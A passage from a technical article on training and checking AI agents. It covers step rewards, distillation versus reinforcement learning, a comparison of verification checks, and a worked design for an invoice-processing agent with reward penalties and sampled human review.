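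Emadi therefore proposes starting with the count and shifting weight to perfect runs as the policy improves. This gives a theoretical argument for the order that worked for Uesato and colleagues, though Emadi doesn't train a system this way in any of the five main tests.

*LeanPRM* (2026) lists the main sources of step labels in mathematics: human annotators, continuations sampled from each step, and now the proof checker Lean. Continuations are easy to collect, but they derive a step's score from final outcomes, so they miss any error that the outcome check misses. How labels are turned into rewards also matters. A step's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average action at that point. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding a step by its advantage leads to the best policy, while rewarding the expected final score after the step may not. Outside mathematics, labels are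 harder to get. Of 42 credit assignment methods that Chenchen Zhang examined closely, 32 deal with steps whose correctness nobody can check directly.

### Copying an expert who sees more

In distillation, a developer uses a simulator to train an expert that sees the full state, then trains a learner to copy the expert from partial observations. The alternative is to train the learner by reinforcement learning on those observations alone. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on simulated walking tasks where the learner sees only the last few camera images.

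When the simulated body moved exactly as commanded, distillation with DAgger gave the best results on all three tasks and took less computing time. Song and colleagues then added random noise to the motors, and as the noise grew, reinforcement learning overtook distillation. Giving the learner more images sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not distillation.

Suppose one image in a hundred is misleading. If the body moves predictably, a learner that has seen a few clear images can work out its current position even when the latest image is bad. If every movement is random, earlier images don't help, and the learner misreads its position in 1% of steps. Over 50 steps, the probability of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39%. Song and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no policy limited to the images can avoid drifting from the expert at a rate proportional to the number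 of steps. Reinforcement learning looks for the best action given what the learner can see, rather than trying to match the expert. That action may be more cautious than the expert's.

With motor noise of 0.2, learners also did better when they copied experts trained with more noise than when they copied experts trained with the same noise. The improvement was substantial for the humanoid and slight for the dog. Experts trained with more noise tend to act similarly in similar positions, so misjudging the position matters less.

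These experiments are also relevant to whether behaviour cloning gets worse as runs get longer. Foster and colleagues found that length had little effect when the learner could represent the expert's policy exactly. Song and colleagues' learners could not, because the expert used information missing from the images. Plain behaviour cloning fell further behind as runs grew from 50 to 450 steps, while DAgger was less affected. This suggests that a mismatch between expert and learner does more damage than a shortage of recordings.

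The camera images revealed most of the state, which favours distillation. Distillation fails outright when the learner has to seek out information. An expert that sees the whole active maze walks straight to the reward, so a perfect copy never fetches the clue and is right half the time. Reinforcement learning can learn to fetch the clue in short mazes but failed at 250 steps. A better teacher for the long maze would see only what the agent sees, so it would have to fetch the clue itself. In the Northfield case, the clerk would label the agent's screens without access to her own inbox. She would then sometimes write "ask the customer", a label her ordinary work would never produce.

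### What each check could have caught

| Check | What it requires | An error it can catch | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tests | A way to mark the answers | Frequent mistakes | A carry across 30 columns |
| Structured tests | An idea of what might go wrong | The same long carry | Numbers with leading zeros, if nobody thinks of them |
| Exhaustive proof | An exact definition and a finite set of situations | Any error in those situations | A misread name in the input |
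| Invariants | A relation that must hold, and often extra queries | A filter that the API ignored | "Tumour margin" counted as "tumour" every time |
| Replay | A restorable environment and a scorer | A step that changes the outcome | A mistake that the agent repeats every time |
| Human reading | Time, and knowledge from outside the log | A news digest full of error codes | A coherent false story |

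Only some of these can prevent harm. Tests and proofs are done before a system goes into use, and an invariant can block a wrong result during a run, but replay and reading usually come afterwards. None of the six would have caught the Northfield error without a fact from outside the trace, such as the sender's street or customer number.

Combining checks helps to the extent that they miss different errors. Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will together miss 4% if their misses are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. After one model has checked a log, querying another database may therefore catch more of the remaining errors than having a second model read the same log.

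Replay can be expensive, so it matters how much each repetition adds. Emadi gives a formula for *W* repetitions whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ:

effective number of repetitions = *W* / [1 + (*W* − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0.2, 500 repetitions count as only five independent ones. This limit applies to conclusions about a kind of step across many tasks, because repetitions from one starting point share its peculiarities. It doesn't apply to testing a single step in a single run, provided the replay restores the full state and draws fresh random numbers each time. The outcomes are then independent given that state, so every repetition counts in full. Chenchen Zhang recommends also repeating the unchanged run several times, because the differences between those copies show how much variation the replay itself introduces.

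### An agent that files invoices

Suppose a company wants an agent to process 50,000 supplier invoices a year. For each one, the agent reads the document, finds the supplier and the purchase order, chooses a tax category, makes the ledger entry and schedules the payment. Auditors examine 500 of the invoices a year later.

The audit is a poor training signal. If 2% of entries are wrong, there are 1,000 errors a year, and the auditors can expect to find ten. The other obvious signal is whether the accounting program accepted the entry, and it is worse. The program accepts any valid tax category, so training an agent on acceptance would reward a valid but wrong category as much as the right one.

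The company should start with supervised training on invoices old enough to have passed an audit or a careful review. Some of the clerks' choices will depend on phone calls and emails that the agent can't access. In those cases, the company should either add that information to the agent's input or change the label to "ask". The company can then run the agent on copies of new invoices, without letting it post anything, and have clerks label the situations the agent gets into.

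Reinforcement learning can follow in a copy of the accounting system, on past invoices whose correct entries are known. The scorer should compare the supplier, amount, tax category and payment separately, so that one mistake doesn't erase the credit for everything else. It also has to put a price on errors. Let a right entry be worth 1 point, passing the invoice to a clerk 0.5, and a wrong entry −20. If the agent's chance of being right is *p*, filing the entry is the better choice when:

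*p* − 20(1 − *p*) > 0.5, so *p* > 97.6%

If a wrong entry merely scored 0, the agent would learn to file whenever it was more than 50% sure.

Before launch, the company should test the agent on cases built to cause trouble, such as two suppliers with the same name, credit notes and duplicate invoices. Tax rates belong in ordinary code, where a program can check every combination of country and category.

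During each run, the harness can test whether the lines add up to the total and whether every figure appears in the invoice. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a similar checker for financial questions, which tests the arithmetic and the sources of the figures without access to the right answer. Such a checker would pass a correct sum entered under the wrong supplier. Comparing the ledger with each supplier's monthly statement would expose that error, because the right supplier's statement would list an invoice that the ledger doesn't show for that supplier. The harness should also confirm the supplier's bank details before any payment. Emadi's theory favours evenly spaced checkpoints when every step degrades the signal equally, but it doesn't account for payments being harder to reverse than ledger entries.

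A wrong tax category can pass all these tests, since the total and the supplier are both right. People therefore need to review a sample, say 300 invoices a month. They should choose the category before they see the agent's choice, because a plausible entry is easy to approve. If 2% of entries have the wrong category, the chance of finding at least one in a month is:

1 − 0.98^300 = 99.8%

The company would then learn of the problem after about 80 wrong entries instead of 1,000. An error that affects only one invoice in 500 has a 45% chance of appearing in a given month's sample, so part of the sample should come from unusual groups, such as new suppliers and foreign currencies.

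For every run, the company should keep the documents, the tool replies, the model version and a snapshot of the relevant records. Supplier details change over a year, and without the old ones nobody can replay the decision.

The audit then works best as an independent test of the other checks. If the monthly reviews put the error rate at 0.5%, the auditors should find two or three errors in 500 invoices. If they find ten, the reviewers are probably missing the same errors as the agent.
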